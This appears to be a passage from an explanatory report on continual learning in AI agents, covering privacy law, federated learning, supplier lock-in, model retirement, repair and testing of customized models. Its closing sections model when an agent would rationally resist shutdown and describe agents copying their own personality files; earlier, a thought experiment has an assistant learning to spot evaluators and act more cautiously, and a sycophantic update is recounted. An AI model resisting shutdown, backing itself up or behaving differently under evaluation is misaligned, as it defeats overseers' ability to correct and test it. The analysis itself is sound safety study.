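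Suppliers can change these defaults. Until March 2023, OpenAI could train on API customers' data unless they opted out. The promises cover only training, so a supplier can still store a business's notes and use them to serve that business. Under today's terms, an agent can therefore learn from its work for years without the supplier training the shared model on any of it.

### Personal data in the records

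An agent's records often include personal data, such as names, emails and complaints. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect personal data only for a specific purpose and forbids using it later for an incompatible one. Training a model for other companies is a different purpose from resolving a customer's complaint, so a supplier may not be allowed to reuse the complaint records for it.

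An AI supplier that handles personal data for a business is normally a "processor", which may act only on the business's instructions. If the supplier uses the data to improve its own shared model, it has chosen its own purpose, so it becomes a "controller" for that use and needs its own legal basis.

Consent is one possible legal basis for using personal data. People have to give it freely, for a specific use they understand, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A supplier would struggle to get consent from everyone who appears in its customers' records, because it has no direct contact with most of them. It could instead rely on a legitimate interest in improving its model, but it would then have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest.

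People can also demand deletion in some cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other basis for keeping the data. A supplier can comply by editing one customer's notes or retraining that customer's adapter. Removing one person's data from a shared model is much harder, since retraining is expensive and researchers have no fully reliable way to make a trained model forget. European regulators decide case by case whether a model still contains personal data. Until their decisions become more predictable, a supplier has a practical reason to keep each customer's learning separate.

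None of this protects the chemical company's discovery, because a cooling rate isn't personal data. The company has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law for that. The GDPR also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, which limits how much an instance can accumulate about people even if nobody pools the data.

### Pooling updates instead of data

Even when customers agree to pool, merging weights that they trained separately can lose some of what each copy learned. Federated learning makes this less likely by combining the copies often, before they have moved far apart, and it leaves the raw data where it is. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, and Google has used it to improve word suggestions in its phone keyboard. One round works like this:

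1. A central server sends the current weights, $w_t$, to a group of phones.
2. Each phone $k$ trains them on its own $n_k$ examples and gets slightly different weights, $w^k_{t+1}$.
3. The phone sends back the change, but not the examples.
4. The server averages the changes, counting phones with more examples more heavily.

If the phones have $n$ examples in total, the new shared weights are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w^k_{t+1} - w_t\right)$$

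The changes to a customer's model can still reveal the data behind them. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that someone who sees the update from a small batch of examples can sometimes reconstruct the original images or text. To prevent this, engineers can use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server read only the sum of all the changes. But this also makes it harder to notice a participant who sends a harmful update. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel worries that users could plant backdoors, or hidden harmful behaviours, in a model that learns from all of them.

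The finished model can leak as well. Differential privacy limits this by capping the size of each participant's change and adding random noise to the total. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any set of outcomes $S$,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

where $M$ is the training procedure and $D$ and $D'$ are sets of data that differ only in whether they include one participant. If $\varepsilon = 1$, taking part can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. The model can therefore learn a new word that thousands of people type, but it will learn very little that only one person knows.

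That is what a keyboard maker wants, but it doesn't help the chemical company much. Without the noise, the shared model might learn the cooling rate, and the company would lose its secret even if nobody ever saw its records. Enough noise would keep the secret safe, but the cooling rate would then stay in the company's own agent. Federated learning protects the people in the records better than it protects a firm's know-how, and adding enough noise to protect both leaves the most unusual lessons unpooled.

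Training on customers' own computers is also awkward for suppliers that keep their weights secret. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to send their best models to those computers, or else train on their own servers, where they would already have the customers' data.

### Would experienced agents tie customers to a supplier?

Patel expects continual learning to let suppliers charge more. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If agents improved with each session, switching suppliers would be like dismissing an employee who had spent months getting to know the organization, then training a replacement from scratch. Patel compares this with cloud computing, where providers earn high margins because moving is slow and expensive for customers.

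Even if he is right, the supplier doesn't have to keep the agent's lessons out of the shared model. The customer stays because a rival's new agent would lack those lessons, which is still true if the supplier shares them with its other customers' agents. The supplier only needs to stop the customer from taking them to a rival. Many of the lessons that make an agent hard to replace, such as which manager approves which invoice, would also be useless to anyone else.

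We can test part of the argument by looking at how easily firms change suppliers now. TechCrunch reported on 20 August 2026 that OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic among American businesses. The figures, 43.5 per cent of businesses paying Anthropic and 39.7 per cent paying OpenAI, come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software (Enterprise DNA, 2026). *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) explains that analysts rely on such records because neither AI company publishes its finances. Ramp's index covers more than 70,000 businesses, mostly in the United States. It shows how many of them pay each supplier, but not how much they use or spend (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*).

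These shares can change quickly. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic in October and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, gained 2.2 percentage points in a month to reach 6.3 per cent.

But a supplier can gain customers without anyone leaving its rivals. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* examined January 2026, when Anthropic's share rose from 16.7 to 19.5 per cent. About 4 per cent of each company's customers were cancelling every month, and 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Even if every business that left OpenAI that month had gone to Anthropic, they would have been less than half of Anthropic's new customers, so most were evidently adding a second supplier. Still, leaving is not rare, since about 39 per cent of customers will have cancelled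 within a year if 4 per cent cancel each month.

Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) later reported, in May, that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, but the evidence supports less switching than that figure suggests. The report also found that 52 per cent of businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. Given the two companies' shares at the time, about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers must also have been paying OpenAI, so some of the 43 per cent must have left a different supplier or kept their old one alongside Anthropic.

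Counting businesses could also miss lock-in among the biggest customers, because 1 per cent of firms account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. However, Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that the firms spending most per employee use several suppliers. Businesses have also told Ramp that their contracts with the two companies aren't very restrictive, though this is hearsay. Ramp has an interest in easy switching, because in August it launched a service that sends each request to the cheapest model that can do the job (Ramp, 2026).

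Customers of Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects programmers' applications to many models, switch much faster. Within a month of a model's peak, three-quarters of the teams using it had moved to another, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Six in ten of those teams chose a model from a different developer. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 64 per cent in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, to about 32 per cent by Vercel's November report. But Vercel's customers chose a tool built for changing models, so they probably switch more readily than most.

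Changing the model inside a working product takes more effort. Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un* describes an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47 per cent of their companies had replaced the model in a system they were using. Of those, 70 per cent needed at least several weeks of extra technical work, and only 13 per cent found the change almost effortless. In 45 per cent of cases, the new model did worse, or the company had to rebuild part of the application or go back to the old model. Some of these companies may have stayed with the same supplier, but changing supplier would hardly be easier.

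Executives may underestimate this work. In a survey by Zapier, a company that sells automation software, 89 per cent thought they could change AI supplier within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried to switch, and 58 per cent of those reported trouble, according to Pipeline.

So switching suppliers already costs firms something, but many will do it for a better or cheaper model. Kharazian wrote in May that "the pace of development overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness". If models improved more slowly, firms would have less to gain by switching, and an agent's experience would matter more. We can't tell from these figures what will happen once agents learn deeply from each customer, because the products they cover mostly don't learn that way. But a firm that pays two suppliers would have experienced agents from both, which would make it easier to drop either one.

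### What a departing customer can take

The more of an agent's experience a customer can export, the less that experience ties the customer to one AI provider. Text is the easiest part to export, and users can already move an assistant's notes from one provider to another.

European law gives customers some help in moving their data. Under the GDPR, people can get a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided to a company, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Regulators interpret this to include records of what people did, but not conclusions the company drew from those records. A user could therefore get a copy of their chats, but perhaps not of everything an assistant had inferred about them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move their data to a competitor, but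 exempts the provider's trade secrets.

It isn't clear how these rules apply to an adapter that a supplier has trained on a customer's data. But an adapter works with only one base model, so a departing customer would have more use for the records it was trained on, which a new supplier could also train on.

Suppliers also save some of an agent's state in a form that customers can't read. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla AI, describes this practice in OpenAI's API. A model can write hidden reasoning and reuse it in later steps. OpenAI's software can also compact a long conversation into an encrypted item, which the customer can store and send back to OpenAI but can't read or convert for another company's model. Anthropic and Google encrypt their models' saved reasoning too.

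This hidden state can be valuable. With the reasoning kept and compaction turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test based on unfamiliar interactive games, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. The test measured performance within a game, though, which is much shorter than months of work for one employer. A customer who wants to leave can ask the model for a plain-text summary, but that carries over only its conclusions and some of the context. Mozilla AI has an interest in developers worrying about this loss, because it is building an open-source tool meant to give them control over their own models and agents.

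Although customers and rival suppliers cannot read the encrypted saved state, OpenAI's own systems have to be able to use it. The encryption can therefore make a customer less likely to leave, but it does not make the instance any harder for OpenAI to pool or replace.

### What it would take to get customers to share

A supplier that learns from all its customers can improve its model faster, attract more customers and get more data to learn from. Patel thinks this would push developers to release new models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, a competitor that released a slightly worse model immediately could use those four months to catch up.

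Patel expects suppliers to get the data by subsidizing customers who let the model train on their sessions, especially customers whose work is difficult and valuable. Google similarly gives people free search because it gains from their use. He also thinks suppliers might refuse to sell their best models to firms that won't share.

A firm would have reason to agree if

$$s + v > c$$

where $s$ is the subsidy, $v$ is how much more the supplier's best model is worth to the firm than the best one it could get elsewhere without sharing, and $c$ is what the firm would lose if competitors benefited from its know-how. If another supplier offers an equally good model without this condition, $v$ is zero and the first supplier has to rely on the subsidy. At present, with most of Anthropic's customers already paying OpenAI too, a supplier that withheld its best model would probably drive work to its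 rivals.

That could change if one supplier got well ahead, or if experienced agents made it expensive for customers to switch suppliers. A supplier could then use its hold on customers to demand their data. So the switching costs that Patel predicts could lead to more pooling, even though they arise because customers' agents have learned things that other agents haven't.

The GDPR limits how far a supplier can press individuals to share their data. Their consent may not count as freely given if, to get the service, they must allow a use of their data that the service doesn't need. But this doesn't stop a supplier from bargaining with a firm over records that contain no personal data.

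### Consumers, firms and devices

The incentive to pool looks stronger for consumers. Most people have no competitors to worry about, many never change a default setting, and suppliers can learn from the questions and corrections of a very large number of users. The information that stays separate is mainly personal, such as a user's job or diet, and isn't useful to other people's assistants.

Firms with valuable know-how have more reason to keep it separate, and their contracts already let them. The small group of firms that pays for most AI use includes many that a supplier would most like to learn from, and these firms also have the most bargaining power. A smaller company with ordinary work has less to protect and might agree to share in exchange for a discount. It may also share indirectly by using a product like Cursor's, whose maker trains one model on the reactions of programmers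 at many firms. The shared model will therefore probably gain widely useful skills from most firms, but not their facts, customers' details or trade secrets.

On phones and personal computers, pooling depends on who controls the software. A phone maker can use federated learning to collect common patterns from millions of devices, but it has little reason to collect habits that only one owner has. Someone who trains an open-weight model at home doesn't have to share what it learns and has little to gain from doing so, and no supplier has the access to collect it. What home-trained models learn is therefore the least likely to be pooled, but few people train one.

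## What pulls customized systems back to a common model?

Even if nobody pools what customized systems learn, customers may replace those systems with a newer shared model. The shared model keeps improving, and suppliers retire the old models that customizations depend on. One model is also easier to repair and test than thousands of variants. How much of a customization survives the change depends mostly on whether its owner kept the data used to create it.

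### A fork ages while the shared model improves

A fork falls behind as the alternatives improve, even if its own performance stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Some of them led by less than the index's margin of error, so not every new leader gave customers a good reason to switch.

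The rate of improvement is a better guide to how quickly a fork becomes outdated. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most firms with a fork also start with a weaker model, because the developers of the strongest models don't publish their weights. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best model overall, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

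Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months. This estimate counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading developers don't always release their best models.

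If these trends continue, a firm that forks the best open-weight model and never updates it will be about 22 points behind the best model after a year. Whether this matters depends on the job. If training puts the fork $a$ points ahead on its own task, and shared models gain $g$ points a year on that task, the fork stays ahead for $a/g$ years. A hypothetical 6-point lead would last 18 months if shared models gained 4 points a year. But if a cheap fork already sorts invoices almost without mistakes, its owner has little reason to replace it, however good other models become.

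BloombergGPT is the best-known example of a specialized model that general models soon overtook. The model, described in *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023), had 50 billion weights, and about half of its training text came from financial documents collected by Bloomberg, the financial data company. It did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023.

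Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places.

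Scale probably explains much of GPT-4's advantage. Epoch AI estimates that training it took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of training text, BloombergGPT took about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$, less than a hundredth as many. Bloomberg also trained its model from scratch, while most firms now start from a capable open-weight model and so don't have to match a large developer's whole training run. The comparison shows that specialized data couldn't make up for a hundredfold difference in computing power, but it doesn't rule out that specialized training improves a strong base model.

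A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o also lost its lead quickly. The startup Cosine trained it on examples of software engineers at work. In August 2024 it had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, with 43.8 per cent of the problems solved, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Nine weeks later, Anthropic reported 49 per cent for a new version of its general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The companies ran the test with different software around their models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But a customer choosing between the two would have had little reason to pay extra for the specialized one.

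### What survives a move to a newer model

The owner of an ageing fork doesn't have to choose between keeping it and losing the customization. Bloomberg still had its financial documents after GPT-4 overtook its model, and Cosine could train another model on its engineering examples. Rebasing uses such data to customize a newer base model:

1. The owner saves the data behind the customization, including past requests, good answers or scores, and the tests that the old version had to pass.
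2. The owner chooses a newer base model and converts the saved data to its format.
3. The owner trains a new adapter or fork on the data, starting from the new base model's weights.
4. The owner compares the result with the old version, both on average and on individual cases that the old version got right.
5. If the new version is good enough, the owner moves users to it and discards the old weights.

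In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured what a user loses by skipping the retraining. They trained adapters for 19 people who had labelled films with one of 15 tags, then upgraded the base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 has fewer layers and a different vocabulary, so the old adapters couldn't be loaded. With a general adapter that had learned film tagging but not each user's habits, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points for the smaller model and 12.1 points for the larger one. Retraining on each user's saved films and tags brought accuracy to just over 2 points above the old level.

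The researchers also tested a milder update that changed the base model's weights but kept its structure. The old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the updated models got wrong 23 per cent of the cases that the old ones had got right. A customer who relied on one of those answers would notice, but a firm that looked only at average accuracy would miss many of the new mistakes, because the updated models also got some cases right that the old ones had got wrong.

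An owner who has deleted the users' choices can still rebase by using the old model as a teacher. The phone runs the old personal model on saved film descriptions without their tags, and records how probable it considers each tag. If $z_\ell(x)$ is the old model's score for tag $\ell$ on film $x$, the probability is

$$p_T(\ell \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_\ell(x)}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{z_{\ell'}(x)}}$$

The phone then unloads the old model and trains an adapter on the new one to give similar probabilities, $p_S$, by minimizing the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_T \parallel p_S)$, which is zero when $p_S$ equals $p_T$. The two models can have different vocabularies because the method compares only their probabilities for the 15 tags. This method kept accuracy at its old level and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the real tags. For the larger model, it took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20 per cent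 of the battery, so a phone could do it overnight while charging.

Learning from the old model worked less well on other tasks. For writing headlines, retraining on the user's own headlines was still better. The film experiment also included only 19 users and used models of 2 to 4 billion weights, so it is better evidence that rebasing can work than of how much a large company's fork would lose.

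Rebasing many adapters doesn't have to cost much in computing. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a supplier with 2,000 adapters that each take four hours to retrain on one GPU, or 8,000 GPU-hours for every update of the base model. The paper calls this a significant burden, but at the rent of $2 an hour used earlier, it costs $16,000, or $8 per adapter. Even if the supplier changed the base model every seven weeks, each adapter would cost about $60 a year. The paper's method starts from a mixture of the old adapter and the changes in the base model, and it reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives tested. Retraining a full fork costs more, and checking that each new version works may too.

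Progress in base models gives customers a reason to return to a common one, but not to make their systems alike. When they rebase, they lose whatever the old weights had picked up that the saved data doesn't record, including accidental changes from years of small updates. Some of these changes can survive if customers train the new model on the old model's answers, but this passes on the old model's mistakes along with its skills. Retraining on the original data instead can leave many of those mistakes behind.

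### Retirement dates and the end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

Owners of open-weight models can decide when to rebase. Customers who fine-tune a supplier's private model can't, because the supplier keeps the weights and decides when to stop running them. Each old model takes up servers that could run a newer one, and its remaining users fill smaller and smaller batches. This table combines shutdown dates from OpenAI, for programmers' access through its API, with release dates from Epoch AI:

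| Model | Released | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 26 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |

These dates don't show that models' lives are getting shorter, because a recent model can only be on the list if OpenAI is retiring it early. But a customer who builds on one of OpenAI's models should expect to move to another within about two years. The recommended replacement can change before the customer moves. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5. By November, still before GPT-5's shutdown, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

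OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialized versions and as little as two weeks for previews. It can move faster for safety or legal reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 October 2026. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated servers that keep a model running after its shutdown date.

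Until recently, customers who lost a fine-tuned model when OpenAI retired its base could fine-tune a newer one instead. OpenAI once reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API since August 2023, though many of these may have been experiments. It is now closing the service in stages:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model.
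- On 2 July, it stopped new training by organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop new training by everyone else.

OpenAI will keep existing fine-tuned models running until it retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 only eight days after the last training date. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only the GPT-4.1 models were still open to supervised fine-tuning, and only o4-mini to reinforcement learning. The developer also asked whether the money they had spent on training would be wasted. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for October 2026. If the developer is right, customers who fine-tuned through this service will soon have no supported model with their own weights, unless they arrange dedicated servers.

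For some of these customers, the easiest replacement is a shared model with better instructions. OpenAI recommends ordinary GPT-5.5 to users of a fine-tuned GPT-4. If the newer model can do the same work from a prompt, the customer may lose only what it spent on the old training. Other customers can take their data to one of the startups that train open-weight models. They would then have weights that no supplier can retire, though they would need somewhere to run them. The closure will reduce the number of custom versions at OpenAI but may increase the number elsewhere.

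### Repairing one model or thousands

A supplier with one shared model can also correct its mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

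OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI repaired the model for all of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users in less than a week.

Suppose OpenAI had instead served 2,000 forks, each of which a customer had trained further after the faulty update. To repair them, it would have to:

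1. work out which forks descended from the faulty version;
2. test each one for flattery, because the customer's training might have strengthened or weakened it;
3. restore the earlier base model and rebase each affected fork on it, using the customer's saved data;
4. check that the repaired fork still did the customer's work;
5. persuade customers who ran their own copies to install the new version.

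The computing would be manageable. If these were adapters that took four GPU-hours each, as in Xu and colleagues' example, 1,000 GPUs could retrain them all in eight hours. Checking them could take much longer. If one engineer needed a day for each customer, the job would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years. A supplier could automate much of this, but OpenAI's automated tests missed the original problem. The update did well on those tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

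Forks that learn separately could each learn to flatter their own users from those users' ratings. OpenAI would then have no common version to trace the problem to and no single date to roll back to. It could keep regular backups of every fork, but restoring one from three months ago would also erase three months of useful learning. To keep that learning, OpenAI would have to remove the data that taught the fork to flatter and train it again.

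Forks with shallower customization are easier to repair. A supplier can add a line to the system prompt of every fork it hosts, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night, though forks may respond differently. It can also detach an adapter and serve the customer from the shared base model until a new adapter is ready. But even an assistant that differs only in its memories of the user can complicate a repair. OpenAI found that these memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. Restoring the old weights didn't change the memories.

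A bad update to a shared model, however, reaches everyone at once. If 2,000 forks learned separately, one could go wrong without affecting the others. A supplier of a shared model can reduce this risk by giving an update to a few users first, but the April trial shows that such a test can miss a fault.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Before a release, developers and outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and check that it refuses harmful requests. The results apply to customers' instances only if those instances behave like the tested version. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators currently treat a system as fixed at release and should instead study how its behaviour develops as it learns.

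The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways its imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, could drift from the version that passed evaluation. In the first, CodeBot works with security researchers and comes to know more about attacking software than evaluators thought it did. In the second, users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose. CodeBot learns that an objection usually means it should have helped, which makes it easier for someone with a bad purpose to persuade it. In the third, CodeBot learns to recognize the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and responds to them more cautiously.

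All of this could happen without an attack if CodeBot simply learns from ordinary users what pleases them. But the example is a thought experiment, and the initiative says continual learning on this scale hasn't reached the leading models.

One of the initiative's proposals is to limit how far a deployed system may move from the tested version before someone has to test it again. In the notation of the first section, if $z_0$ is the tested state and $z_t$ the state after some time in use, a limit of this kind could be

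$$\max_{x \in X} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid z_t, x) \parallel p(\cdot \mid z_0, x)\big) \le \delta$$

where $X$ is a set of test inputs and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed. The difficulty is in choosing $X$ and $\delta$. A new writing style could change the answers to nearly every input without doing any harm, while a dangerous change might affect only a few requests that aren't in $X$. The initiative also suggests keeping a log of what a system learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts that make it safe, and having regulators monitor systems continuously. It considers none of these ideas fully developed.

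Testing also takes more work as versions multiply. A developer that releases one shared model every seven weeks has to test seven or eight versions a year. If it served 2,000 forks and updated each of them weekly, it would have 104,000 versions to test. It couldn't give each one the weeks of expert attention that a major release gets, so it would have to rely on automated tests or check only a sample.

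Central updating doesn't guarantee that customers get the version that evaluators tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports an audit of public documents from seven model developers and six companies that host models. None of the 13 disclosed enough for an outsider to trace a published safety evaluation all the way to the system that users were reaching. Even when the weights are the same, the provider may have changed the system prompt, the filters or the rules that decide which model answers. A supplier with one shared model could fix this by publishing version numbers and linking its evaluations to them, but a supplier with thousands of forks would also have to evaluate the forks.

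### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law could also discourage some customers from changing a model. The EU AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model duties such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. In July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested that this should normally happen only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The firm's duties then generally cover only what it changed.

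Very few customers will reach that threshold. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a customer would need nearly 5 trillion tokens to reach it by ordinary fine-tuning of all the model's weights. A customer that trained on a billion tokens of its own records would reach about a five-thousandth of the threshold. These rules therefore give an ordinary firm almost no reason to prefer the shared model, though they could affect a vendor that trains an open-weight model very heavily.

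The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, are stricter. Once they take effect, a company that substantially modifies such a system will take over the provider's duties, including managing risks and showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't foresee it in its assessment and it affects whether the system complies, or if it changes what the system is for. A company can also take on these duties by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, even if it doesn't change the weights.

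The Act allows a high-risk system to keep learning. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and included them in its original assessment and documentation. A supplier could therefore let a hiring assistant learn each employer's job titles within limits it had already tested. Describing in advance what an assistant might learn would be much harder if its weights could change without limit. The law thus favours customization that stays close to a tested version, at least in the areas it treats as high-risk.

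### Learning inside the company, snapshots for everyone else

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes a plausible outcome in which developers let models learn freely only inside the company. This could give them the benefits of continual learning without releasing systems they can't test. A developer would use a freely learning agent for its own work and perhaps share it with a few trusted partners for difficult research. The developer would regularly take a snapshot of the agent, test it and release it to customers to replace the previous one, as fast as testing allowed.

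Customers would then get much of what the internal agent had learned, but their own copies wouldn't drift far between releases. Each copy could still have its own notes, which would carry over to the next snapshot. The essay distinguishes bounded learning, which can't take a system arbitrarily far from its tested version, from unbounded learning, which can. It suggests that bounded learning stored in readable text may be enough to automate most office work. If so, developers would lose little by keeping unbounded learning to themselves.

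The essay's forecast assumes that regulators won't object to a large gap between the systems a company uses and those it sells, and that open-weight developers won't put the company under pressure. Either assumption could fail. The essay predicts that some open-weight developers will release agents with unbounded learning once the technique is widespread. If those agents are much better at their jobs than agents with bounded learning, companies that had planned to withhold theirs may release them too. Open-weight models currently trail by four to six months on general ability, so a company might not be able to withhold its agents for long, though the lag could be different for a new way of learning.

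Difficult research could also create demand for agents that learn without limits. Like Byrnes, the essay suggests that an agent working for years on mathematics or cancer may have to change its weights, and a laboratory might not want to wait for the next snapshot. The essay suggests that the developer could still limit such an agent's drift, for example by giving it a little training towards its intended character every day before it goes back to work. This would correct its behaviour without removing its new knowledge, if the two can be separated. The essay leaves open how likely the whole scenario is, and whether the main risks will come from agents that developers keep or from those they release.

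## Does customization make an AI hard to replace?

The replaceability argument only works if an agent has a duplicate that can take over, and after months of separate work it may no longer have one. Whether that gives it a reason to resist shutdown depends on how the substitute differs from the agent. A substitute with less know-how would still pursue the agent's goal, though more slowly, but one with different goals would not, however skilled it was.

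### What shutdown would cost the instance

Suppose an instance that keeps running would achieve an amount $V$ of whatever it values, and a substitute would achieve a share $s$ of that amount. Shutdown then costs the instance

$$V - sV = (1 - s)V$$

In a hypothetical case, an agent has spent six months moving a company's records to a new system and has two years of work left. If a fresh copy of the shared base model starts at half the agent's speed and catches up steadily over six months, it loses 1.5 months of work out of 24, so $s$ is about 94 per cent.

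The agent's goals might also have changed. Perhaps it now cares about preserving every old record, while a copy with the original goal just wants a system that works, and would achieve only 30 per cent of what the agent values. The losses would be:

| Substitute | Share achieved ($s$) | Cost of shutdown to the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 100% | None |
| Backup from a month ago | 99.8% | 0.2% |
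| Fresh copy without six months of context | 94% | 6% |
| Copy with different goals | 30% | 70% |
| Copy that works against the instance's goal | Below zero | More than 100% |

A fresh copy's missing know-how matters more when there is less time to rebuild it. If the fresh copy took over with six months of work left, the instance would lose 25 per cent of what it values, and with one month left, it would lose 46 per cent. But a copy with different goals doesn't come to share the instance's goals just by getting better at the job. If their goals conflict, the copy's greater skill could even increase the loss.

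An operator can still restore a customized instance from a full backup, however far it has diverged. But the instance is no longer equivalent to the others that started from the same base model.

A backup protects the agent's goal only if somebody will restore it. After a hardware failure, the owner would gladly do so. But an owner who shut the agent down because of what it was trying to do would choose a different substitute. If $q$ is the chance that the owner restores the backup, the expected share is

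$$s = q\,s_{\text{backup}} + (1-q)\,s_{\text{other}}$$

If the month-old backup and a fresh copy are equally likely, the agent would expect to lose about 3 per cent. If its goals have changed and the owner wants the original ones back, $q$ is close to zero and the agent loses 70 per cent. An exact duplicate would not help in that case either, because an owner who objects to one copy's goal will probably retire the others too.

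A customer also can't restore the same instance once the supplier has retired its base model.

An agent might also back itself up. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which agents copy the files that define their personality and start new agents with those files in context. An agent that has learned only through text would not need to steal weights to do this. Text is easier for people to inspect and correct than weights are, but it is easier for an agent to copy.

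### When a loss becomes a reason to resist

Even a large loss doesn't automatically make resistance worthwhile. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue in *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophy paper on what rational AIs would do. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to earn it because it would take a long time and they would probably fail.

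Suppose that the agent could prevent its shutdown with probability $p$, and that if it tried and failed, the owner would abandon the whole project. Resisting then has an expected value of $pV$, while accepting a substitute is worth $sV$. The agent does better by resisting only if

$$p > s$$

The agent would need more than a 94 per cent chance of success to justify an attempt if the substitute were the fresh copy, but 30 per cent would be enough if it were the copy with different goals. If a failed attempt left the agent no worse off, because the owner would install the same substitute anyway, even a small loss from being replaced would give it a reason to try. The calculation also leaves out anything else the agent values. An agent that cares about honesty or about obeying its owner would have a further reason not to deceive.

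Gallow also tests the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek survival. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from those possible, then uses decision theory to work out which choices they would favour. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's current desires but none towards survival as such. This supports Bostrom's view that goal preservation is the more basic motive. Developers don't pick an AI's desires at random, though, which Gallow accepts is a fair concern.

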